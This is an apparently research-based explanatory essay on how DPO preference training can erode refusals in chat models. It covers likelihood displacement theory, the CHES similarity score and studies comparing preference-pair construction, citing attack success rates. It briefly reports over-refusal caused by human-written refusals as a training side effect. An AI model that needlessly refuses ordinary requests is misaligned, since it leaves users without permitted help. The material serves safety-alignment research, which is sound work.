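| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 40% |

Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the direct successors of the two models in the Razin experiment, and their refusal rates rose after DPO, so DPO doesn't inevitably weaken refusals in small chat models from these families. But the gains were modest, and the trained models still refused fewer than half of the attacks. The study's preferred method, which retrieves relevant material when a request arrives and needs no training, raised the refusal rate of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 95%.

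These figures don't contradict the Razin result, because the models started with very different refusal rates. Those in the MCP study initially refused at most 35% of the attacks, whereas Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially refused about three-quarters or more of the SORRY-Bench prompts. A model that seldom refuses has more room to improve and fewer refusals to lose. The prompts and preference pairs also differed, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the newer models are more robust or the training data was better suited to the task.

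*Suan* also used newer models from these families. DPO had the top harmlessness scores mentioned earlier, but in tests on Llama-3.1 with $\beta$ at 0.01, a tenth of the value in the Razin experiment, both the safety and the quality of the DPO-trained model deteriorated.

With $\beta$ that small, training has to push the model much further to lower the loss. At a margin of 20 nats, the loss is 0.127 if $\beta$ is 0.1 but still 0.598 if $\beta$ is 0.01. The failure in *Suan* thus fits the idea that the outcome depends partly on how far training pushes the model. It does not replicate the Razin result, because the output quality also broke down, whereas the published answers from the Razin models were fluent.

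A proper replication would require fairly modest resources. Razin and colleagues have released their code, and the experiment needed only about 370 preference pairs per model and three or four high-end graphics processors. The most useful version would generate new pairs with a current model, repeat the training at several learning rates and report the refusal rate at each one. If refusals fell only near the learning rate where training becomes unstable, developers could avoid the problem by using a lower one. If refusals also fell at ordinary learning rates, that would suggest the pairs themselves were the cause.

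## Why similar responses push refusals down: the mathematical account

Razin and colleagues trace likelihood displacement to how a language model turns its internal state into probabilities. DPO changes that state to make the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one. If the model represents the two responses similarly, this change can make both less likely and a third response more likely. The researchers proved versions of this result for a simplified model and derived the CHES score from them.

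### How a model scores the next token

After reading a prompt $x$, the network produces a hidden embedding $h_x$, a list of numbers that encodes what it has read. It also stores a list of the same length for every token $z$ in its vocabulary, called the token unembedding $W_z$. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result is the inner product $\langle W_z,h_x\rangle$, also called the token's logit, and for lists of a given length it is largest when they point in the same direction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

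$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{\langle W_z,h_x\rangle}}{\sum_{z'}e^{\langle W_{z'},h_x\rangle}}$$

The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The hidden embedding changes with every token added to the context, but the unembeddings are the same at every position.

In a real network, billions of parameters determine the hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues use a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which treats each hidden embedding as a set of free parameters that training adjusts directly, along with the unembeddings. They also assume infinitely small learning steps, so no step can overshoot and the loss falls continuously. Any drop in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore likelihood displacement.

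### When a single update lowers both responses

Yuan and colleagues derive a condition that doesn't depend on these simplifications. The gradient of a response's log-probability lists how strongly each parameter affects it. Let $g^+$ be the gradient for the chosen response and $g^-$ the gradient for the rejected one. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

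$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current margin. In the first formula, $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is the upward push on the chosen response, and the inner product is the part of the push against the rejected response that carries over to the chosen one.

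The chosen response becomes less likely if the inner product is greater than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. This can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often found. If the inner product is instead greater than $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, both responses become more likely. In safety training, that could make the harmful answer more likely.

Similar responses cause the most harm, even though two identical responses have identical gradients and produce no change. The harm depends on how much log-probability the chosen response loses for each nat of margin. The table gives two invented cases, with the changes in units of $C$.

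| Pair | $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| More similar | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

For every nat of margin gained, the chosen response's log-probability falls by a third of a nat in the first case and two nats in the second. With plain gradient descent, it falls less per step for the more similar pair, because the pair's two gradients nearly cancel. But with RMSProp, the optimizer used in the safety runs, this protection largely disappears if most pairs in the data are similar, because RMSProp scales their small gradients back up.

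### Theorems 1 and 2: which tokens fall and which gain

Razin and colleagues work out what these gradients look like in the simplified model. Theorem 1 covers training on one prompt with single-token responses. It identifies a quantity that pushes the chosen token down:

$$\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The first term is large if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large if the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the same direction as the difference between those two. The exact version of the theorem also has terms that push the chosen token's probability up, which grow with the squared lengths of the unembeddings and the hidden embedding. The chosen token loses probability only when the downward terms outweigh these upward terms.

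Theorem 2 describes what happens to every other token $z$. Its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle+c$$

where $c$ is the same for all these tokens. The tokens that gain the most are therefore the ones best aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings.

DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, which widens the gap between the two tokens' logits fastest. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points the same way, whatever the token means. Earlier research found that directions among unembeddings often correspond to aspects of meaning. "No" and "Never" presumably share a component for negation, and subtracting one from the other removes much of it. The difference may have little to do with negation and could even point towards "Yes".

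Razin and colleagues checked part of this explanation on the six token pairs from their main single-prompt experiments. They split each difference vector into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six pairs. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the parallel part. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the two lengths were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

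These lengths are consistent with the theory, but they don't distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. "Sure" over "Yes" had the most even split, yet words such as "No" and "Never" gained probability in some of its runs. "Yes" over "No" in the same model had a relatively longer right-angled part, 0.71 against 0.49, and only variants of "Yes" gained. A long right-angled part allows unrelated words to gain probability, but it doesn't determine which words do. A more direct test would compare each word's alignment with the difference vector to the probability it gained.

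### A worked example with three words

Suppose a model has only three tokens, and each embedding and unembedding is a list of two numbers. The unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", and the hidden embedding is (2, −4). The logit of "No" is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−4) = 2. Likewise, "Never" has a logit of 1 and "Yes" has −2. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

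Now DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−0.5, −0.5). If the unembeddings stay fixed, training moves the hidden embedding straight in this direction. The table shows the result, including the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$, after moves of one, two, three and four times this difference.

| Multiple of the difference | Hidden embedding | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Logit gap, "No" minus "Never" | DPO loss |
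|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −4) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | (1.5, −4.5) | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.668 |
| 2 | (1, −5) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.644 |
| 3 | (0.5, −5.5) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.621 |
| 4 | (0, −6) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.598 |

By the last row, the gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 1 to 3, as the loss requires. But the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.72 to 0.49, and "Yes" is now equally likely.

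Each step along the path lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and the logit of "Never" by 1. The logit of "No" falls because the vector for "Never" extends further in the direction of "No" than the vector for "No" itself, so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from "No". The vector for "Yes" points the opposite way, so its logit rises by 0.5 per step even though "Yes" does not appear in the training pair.

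The probability of "No" first rises to about 0.80 and then falls. At the start, "Never" is the main competitor, so lowering it frees probability for "No". Once "Never" has little probability left, "Yes" gains more than "Never" loses, and "No" falls. In many of the single-prompt runs, "No" also rose early and then dropped. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same pattern for preferred responses, which slowly gained log-probability before declining, while the dispreferred ones fell throughout. Its separate derivation also finds that the outcome depends heavily on the initial probabilities and on the geometry of the model's outputs.

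The initial probabilities matter because Theorem 2 concerns log-probabilities, which measure proportional growth. The probability of "Yes" grew 37-fold to reach 0.49. If it had started at one in a million, the same growth would have brought it to only 37 in a million. This fits the earlier observation that shifts towards opposite words were more common after SFT.

### What happens if the hidden embedding cannot move

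When each response is a single token, the chosen token's probability can fall only if training changes the hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues prove this by fixing the hidden embedding and letting only the unembeddings change. DPO then adds a multiple of the hidden embedding to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's. This raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen token's probability must rise.

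In the example, adding 0.05 × (2, −4) to the unembedding of "No" and subtracting it from that of "Never" changes their logits from 2 and 1 to 3 and 0. The gap of 3 and the loss of 0.598 are the same as in the last row of the table, but the answer probabilities are very different, with "No" now at 0.95 and "Yes" below 0.01.

Real training changes the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings at the same time, and Theorem 1 covers both. With the numbers in the example, the changes to the unembeddings would have the larger effect. In the last row, moving the hidden embedding lowers the log-probability of "No" at a rate of 0.48, while changing the unembeddings raises it at a rate of 19.3 in the same units. This balance depends on scale, however. If every unembedding were ten times as long and the hidden embedding a tenth as long, all the probabilities would be the same, but the downward rate would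 be 48 and the upward rate 0.19. The example therefore shows how displacement can happen, but not that it must. The outcome in a real model depends on how fast training moves the hidden embeddings compared with the unembeddings, and the simplified model fixes that ratio by assumption.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a different account of where the lost probability goes, based on the push against the rejected response. In this account, a training step that makes one output less likely sends most of the lost probability to whichever other output was already most likely. The less likely the rejected output was to begin with, the stronger this "squeezing effect" is, and the more probability all the remaining outputs lose.

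In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured such a concentration in Pythia-410M, a small language model, during DPO on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. They then weakened the push against rejected responses that were already improbable, and the log-likelihood of chosen responses rose by between 1.2 and 1.3 instead of falling. This is good evidence that continuing to push down improbable responses caused much of the drop for chosen responses in this model.

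Razin and colleagues object to an earlier version of Ren and Sutherland's squeezing argument, which assumed single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. Under those assumptions, the chosen token cannot lose probability, because the upward push on it offsets the squeezing. The objection is sound for single tokens but weaker for full-length responses, where changes to the unembeddings alone can lower the chosen response's probability.

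Squeezing also has trouble explaining the loss of refusals. For a model that refuses most unsafe requests, the most likely output is usually a standard refusal. Squeezing alone would concentrate probability on that refusal, making the model's answers more uniform without making it comply. In the three-word example, squeezing should raise the probability of "No", the other likely answer, when training pushes down "Never". The shift to "Yes" requires the hidden embedding to move. Both effects could still occur in the same run.

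### From single tokens to full responses: Theorem 3 and the CHES score

With longer responses, the chosen response can lose probability in another way. The model uses the same unembeddings at every position, so making a token less likely at one point in the rejected response also affects the chosen response wherever the hidden embeddings are similar.

Theorem 3 describes this effect for one pair of full-length responses. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^-_{k}$ the equivalent for the rejected response. In addition to the effects in Theorem 1, the chosen response falls faster the larger this quantity is:

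$$\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^+|}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

The first double sum compares every position in the chosen response with every position in the rejected one. The second compares the positions in the chosen response with each other.

Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions, and lies between −2 and 2. The error at a position is a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token that actually comes next is one minus its predicted probability, and the entry for every other token is the negative of its predicted probability. If the model predicts the correct next token with near certainty, the error is close to zero, so the position contributes little.

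Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive, so they replaced all of them with one. The double sums then collapse into the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,\qquad H^+=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k,\quad H^-=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|}h^-_k$$

A high score means that the two responses in a pair are similar, and it predicts a larger drop in the likelihood of the chosen one. The formula has the same structure as the condition from Yuan and colleagues, an inner product minus a squared length, but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients. The score takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass per response and no training.

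The score depends heavily on length. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same list of length one. A chosen response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Real hidden embeddings are not identical, but they do tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general instructions. The length-normalized score corrects for this by using averages instead of sums:

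$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\langle H^+,H^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|}-\frac{\lVert H^+\rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

In the invented case, both orders now score zero. Razin and colleagues used this version to select data for the safety experiments.

Neither version is informative for single-token preferences such as "No" over "Never". The model predicts both tokens from the same hidden embedding, that of the prompt, so the score is zero for every pair. Single-token experiments are relevant to the unembedding terms in Theorems 1 and 2, while the CHES score captures only the hidden-embedding terms that longer responses add.

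Other training pairs can also affect the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues proved this for single-token responses on prompts whose hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, which was true of all the Persona prompts they used. Another pair pushes down the probability of the chosen token if that token is the other pair's rejected one. It can also do so if the token doesn't appear in the other pair at all, provided that the model gives the other pair's chosen token a higher probability than its rejected one on the first prompt. Something similar might happen with full refusals, though the proof doesn't cover responses of that length. When most pairs consist of two refusals, a stock phrase can easily appear in the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for another.

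### Testing the CHES score on UltraFeedback

To see whether the CHES score predicts displacement in real networks, Razin and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by score for each model and formed five sets of 512: the lowest-scoring pairs, the highest-scoring pairs, and pairs around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained the model on each set separately for one epoch, or 16 updates, with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, and measured how much the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed. They repeated each run three times.

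In every model, ranking the sets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, while training on the highest-scoring pairs made them much less likely. The researchers report similar results with AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO in place of DPO. Raising the learning rate fivefold or halving it made little difference.

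They compared CHES with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had earlier linked small edit distances to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. For almost every set formed with them, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few drops in likelihood were small.

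The failure of edit distance suggests that similarity in the model's internal state matters more than similarity in wording. Two refusals could be a risky pair even if they share few words, while two answers that differ by only a few words could be safe if the model represents them differently.

Length may account for some of the score's success. Razin and colleagues note that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, while the chosen response was often longer in low-scoring pairs. They used the unnormalized score in this test and didn't compare it with a ranking by relative length alone. Such a ranking would take almost no compute and would show how much the hidden embeddings add.

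The test also measured only how much the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, not which responses became more likely, so even the large drops could have been benign.

### Why DPO stops reinforcing refusals once the margin is wide

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, find another weakness by looking at the strength of each update. They consider contrasting pairs, in which the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is harmful, and treat each response as a single outcome. The DPO update raises the logit of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, and the same factor scales both changes:

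$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. The factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta m}$ as the margin widens. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.12 at a margin of 20 nats and 0.02 at 40.

The factor depends only on the margin, so it shrinks just as much when the harmful answer becomes less likely as when the refusal becomes more likely. Suppose the harmful answer's log-probability falls by 40 nats and the refusal's doesn't change. DPO then almost stops reinforcing the refusal, even though it is no more likely than when training began.

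Zhao and colleagues contrast this with their own loss, DOOR, which trains the model to imitate refusals and separately penalizes harmful answers. DOOR's weight on raising the refusal's logit is always 1. DOOR also slightly lowers the logits of all responses, so raising the refusal's logit is more likely to raise its probability.

The shrinking factor explains why DPO may do little to strengthen refusals, but not why they become rarer. It weakens the push toward the preferred response and the push against the rejected one by the same proportion, so it should also slow displacement. It matters less when both responses are similar refusals, because their margin tends to widen slowly. This keeps the factor near 0.5 for longer, giving the harmful side effects more time to build up.

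Zhao and colleagues' second argument is closer to the Razin account. DPO has no explicit penalty for responses outside the pair, so training to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely could also shift probability from the refusal to some third response. Theorem 2 describes this possibility in terms of unembeddings. Zhao and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens.

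### Limits of the theory

The theorems describe the rate of change at one instant, given the current embeddings. They don't predict where training will end up. In the three-word example, the probability of "No" is rising at the start, so a calculation based on the initial model would have the wrong sign for most of training. Razin and colleagues calculate CHES scores once, before training begins. They found experimentally that these scores predict changes over 16 updates, which the theorems alone don't guarantee.

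CHES is also a rough approximation of Theorem 3. Across three models and two datasets, an average of just over 69% of the theorem's coefficients were positive. The rest were zero or negative, and CHES sets them all to one, which reverses the direction of the effect for the negative ones. CHES also gives predictable words the same weight as surprising ones, whereas Theorem 3 gives predictable words almost none. Refusals contain many predictable words, so this could matter in safety data. Razin and colleagues acknowledge the negative coefficients and justify the simplification by the score's experimental results.

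A more serious limitation is that the simplified model treats the hidden embedding of each context as a separate parameter. When two refusals share an opening, the probability of that opening cancels out of the margin, so in this model training can change it only through the unembeddings. The same is true of answers to prompts outside the training set. In a real network, the same layers compute every hidden embedding. The theory omits these shared layers, which probably carry much of the effect of training from a refusal's later words to its opening, and from training prompts to new ones.

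The theory also doesn't predict in general whether the lost probability goes to harmful text. For single tokens, Theorem 2 identifies which ones gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for full responses, but its coefficients can be positive or negative. They found it difficult to determine which sign is typical for a given kind of response and left the question to future work.

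*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a one-step test in which paraphrases of the preferred response gained probability along with it, while a response that differed in meaning and style barely changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. If downward pushes spill over in the same way, lowering the probability of one refusal would also lower that of other refusals, including the chosen one, with little direct effect on compliant answers. Compliant answers would then become more likely because probabilities add up to one. But the upward push on the chosen refusal should spill over too, and the test doesn't show which effect would be stronger for a pair of refusals.

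## Which preference pairs cause the loss of refusals

In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, only a small part of the data that lowered refusal rates consisted of contrasting pairs, in which the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. For more than 70% of the prompts, the model refused in both answers. The rest included contrasting pairs and pairs in which both answers complied. The researchers did not publish the exact split, but it can be estimated roughly from their refusal rates.

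### Why a cautious model produces few contrasting pairs

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$ each time it answers. Two independent answers will both be refusals with probability $p^2$ and both compliant with probability $(1-p)^2$. The probability of getting one of each is

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is at most one half, and it shrinks as the model becomes more consistent in either direction. It is 18% at $p=0.9$ and about 2% at $p=0.99$.

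Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of its training prompts before DPO. If it had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, about 55% of its pairs would have contained two refusals, and 38% would have contained one refusal and one compliant response. Over 70% actually contained two refusals, so the probability of refusal must have varied widely between prompts. The model almost always refused some requests and almost never refused others, and in both cases the two responses in a pair were usually of the same type.

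Averaged over all prompts, the share of contrasting pairs is twice the difference between the mean refusal probability and the share of double refusals. Llama's mean refusal probability was 0.744 and its share of double refusals was above 0.70, so less than 2 × (0.744 − 0.70), or 8.8%, of its pairs were contrasting. That is at most about 33 of 370. By the same reasoning, between 21% and 26% of its pairs were double non-refusals. Gemma-2B-IT refused 80.5% of its prompts, so up to 21% of its pairs could have been contrasting.

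These figures are estimates because the models generated the pairs at temperature 1, but the researchers measured refusal rates at temperature 0.7. Each percentage point of error in the mean refusal probability moves the limit by two points. If Llama's refusal rate at temperature 1 was 78%, up to 16% of its pairs could have been contrasting, which is still a small minority.

### Same-type pairs in public datasets

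Developers who use existing datasets instead of sampling from their own model can run into the same problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses in two well-known safety preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
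| Pairs kept (chosen safe, rejected unsafe) | 16.0% | 8.0% |

Both responses were unsafe in at least 80% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and both were safe in at least 80% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF mark the safer of two responses, which may still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just the less helpful one. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the Razin data, because "safe" covers harmless answers as well as refusals. But a developer cannot assume that a safety dataset mostly contrasts refusal with compliance.

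### Training on one type of pair at a time

Razin and colleagues trained both models only on pairs in which both responses were refusals and, in separate runs, only on pairs in which neither was. In every case, the chosen responses became less likely and refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset. They give no figures for these runs, so it is unclear which type of pair had the larger effect.

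The drop in refusals after training on double non-refusals is less surprising, because even the chosen responses in those pairs comply. If the chosen response becomes less likely, nothing in the data favours refusing over complying in some other way.

Still, the effect must have spread beyond the prompts in those pairs. The models had complied twice with each of these prompts, so they probably seldom refused them even before training. A drop in refusals like the one on the full dataset would therefore have to come mainly from other prompts. By the estimate above, Llama had only 80 to 95 such pairs, or about three batches of 32, so about three updates may have been enough to cause the drop if the researchers kept the same batch size and trained for one epoch.

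The run on double refusals is better evidence that displacement can weaken refusal, because no response in those pairs complied. The two refusals in such a pair are often very similar. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless instructions appeared in only about 1% of answers. At that rate, at least a quarter of pairs sampled from the same harmful prompts should have that opening in both responses. The shared opening would cancel out of the margin, so DPO would act on whatever differs later in the text.

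*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that on-policy pairs give DPO a weak and noisy training signal, because both responses come from the same model and tend to be alike in style and meaning. The Razin result points to a more serious problem, since training on such pairs made the models worse.

### Similarity scores by pair type

Razin and colleagues also ranked Llama's training pairs by length-normalized CHES score. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. This fits the theory that similar responses cause displacement. Intuitively, two refusals lead the model through similar contexts, while a refusal and a compliant answer usually diverge within a few words.

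The length correction matters for this comparison because a refusal may take only a sentence or two, while a compliant answer can run to hundreds of tokens. The rejected response in a contrasting pair is therefore likely to be longer, which raises the uncorrected score regardless of what the responses contain. Without the correction, many contrasting pairs might have looked like the riskiest in the dataset.

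Razin and colleagues normalized the score for length so that data selection would not favour pairs because of their length. This correction does not follow from the theorem behind the score, which adds up effects over all positions, so longer responses should count for more. The ranking therefore supports the general idea that pairs with similar responses are risky, but it is not a strict test of the theorem.

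### Gold pairs differ in source as well as content

If same-type pairs cause the loss of refusals, DPO on contrasting pairs should not weaken refusals. Razin and colleagues' results with the gold pairs, which each contain a refusal and a non-refusal written by other models, are consistent with this. Training on these pairs did not lower refusal rates, and it made the chosen responses more likely. The same happened with IPO, the related loss from the single-prompt experiments.

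| Change in chosen log-probability (nats) | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| IPO, original pairs | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| IPO, gold pairs | +27.4 | +26.2 |

The comparison is flawed because the learning rates differed. The researchers used the largest stable rate for each dataset, which was $10^{-6}$ for the gold pairs and $5\times10^{-6}$ for the original ones. With RMSProp, a rate one-fifth as large makes parameter changes roughly one-fifth as large, which might explain part of the better outcome with the gold pairs.

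The lower learning rate probably does not explain the whole difference. In Gemma, the gold pairs raised the log-probability of chosen responses almost as much as the original pairs had lowered it, so even the smaller updates changed the model substantially. But the original pairs might also have done less harm at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Razin and colleagues trained on them at that rate while tuning, and could have answered this question by publishing those models' refusal rates.

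Another possible explanation is the source of the responses. Text from another model is usually less probable under the model being trained, so it leaves more room for improvement, and it can also produce larger gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients in the output layer of Llama-3-8B for four harmful prompts. Training the model to imitate a stock refusal gave a gradient of length 58.6, compared with 7.3 for natural responses written for each prompt.

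In the formula for a single DPO update, the upward push on the chosen response is the square of this length. The push would be about 64 times as strong for the stock refusal, making it much harder for the rejected response to lower that refusal's probability. The measurement covers only one layer and a handful of prompts, and the gold refusals were not all stock phrases. Still, it suggests that a refusal by another model might gain probability even if the rejected response were also a refusal. Training on pairs of refusals by other models would show whether contrasting content is necessary.

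### When the chosen response comes from a stronger model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that taking refusals from other models can backfire, although the gold-pair result might seem to suggest that developers should do so. They first ran SFT on six pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and ran three epochs of DPO on each set.

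In the safety test, each model responded to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share that received a 5. The table shows this rate for five kinds of preference pairs. A reward model picked the best and worst responses for the pairs made from the model's own answers and for those from the eleven-model pool.

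| Model | Own answers | Dataset's original pairs | Pool of eleven models | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Larger model chosen, own rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 22% | 25% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 27% | 30% | 56% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 25% | 5% | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 35% | 30% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 41% | 39% | 66% | 68% |

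Pairs of the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. Some differences are too small to mean much with 100 requests, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B. But pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own raised the rate by 29 to 49 percentage points, far too large a difference to be chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to favour surface features of GPT-4o's writing without learning much about safety. When every chosen response came from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model in training, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier could also tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly.

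They did not identify which features were responsible. They tried to remove the obvious ones from a similar set that used the dataset's chosen responses instead of GPT-4o's. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

These pairs may also cause problems partly because labelling responses by their source does not guarantee that the chosen one is safe or that the rejected one is harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that most chosen responses in its copy of PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, which could explain some of the poor results Wang and colleagues got with that dataset's chosen responses. It does not explain their equally poor results with chosen responses from GPT-4o, unless GPT-4o also complied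 with many of the requests. If the model in training had already refused, a refusal by GPT-4o would have created another same-type pair.

These findings are consistent with the gold-pair result because both responses in the gold pairs came from a varied set of models, which made writing style a much weaker clue to which response was preferred. The dataset's original pairs are the closest match in the table, since both responses also came from other models. Training on them worked less well than training on the model's own answers, but for every model it gave much safer results than pairing a stronger model's answers with the model's own.

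*More is Less* ranks ways of building preference pairs but gives no attack success rates from before DPO, so it does not show whether any of them made a model less safe. The success of self-generated pairs also does not mean that double refusals are harmless. The reward model chose the best and worst of several answers, which should produce more contrast than the two answers per prompt in the Razin experiment.

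The ranking also depends on how one measures safety. When Wang and colleagues counted answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, the eleven-model pool did as well as or better than self-generated pairs for all six models. After training on its own answers, Mistral-7B-v0.3 used no such phrase in 68% of its responses, yet GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness score to only 3%. Keyword searches are unreliable, so the GPT-4o scores deserve more weight, but they measure harm, and a model can avoid harm without refusing in the usual words.

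### Refusals in the model's own words

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, provides further evidence that the source of a refusal matters. It describes two ways of building safety pairs for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. Both used the model's ordinary answer after SFT as the rejected response. The chosen response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse.

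Li and colleagues used self-generated refusals because, unlike the human-written ones, they did not make the model refuse too often or cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier. They attribute both problems to the high perplexity of the human-written text, meaning that its words were improbable under the model. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the problems and the strength of the evidence are unclear.

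The two kinds of refusal also differed in content. In the report's example, a user asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal is a brief apology that would fit almost any request. The self-generated one explains what viruses do, says that spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. A model trained on the generic apology could easily learn to give it in response to any request, regardless of who wrote it.

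Over-refusal is the opposite of the loss of refusals seen in the Razin experiment, but both problems could be real. Razin and colleagues tested only unsafe prompts, so their refusal rates would not reveal whether the gold pairs also made the models refuse harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly for natural refusals, saying that stock refusals are easy to learn but also easy to lose when developers fine-tune the model further. To build preference pairs for DPO, they had the model generate 50 answers to each prompt and used two scoring models to rate helpfulness and harm. The chosen response was both safe and helpful, and the rejected response was the most harmful one.

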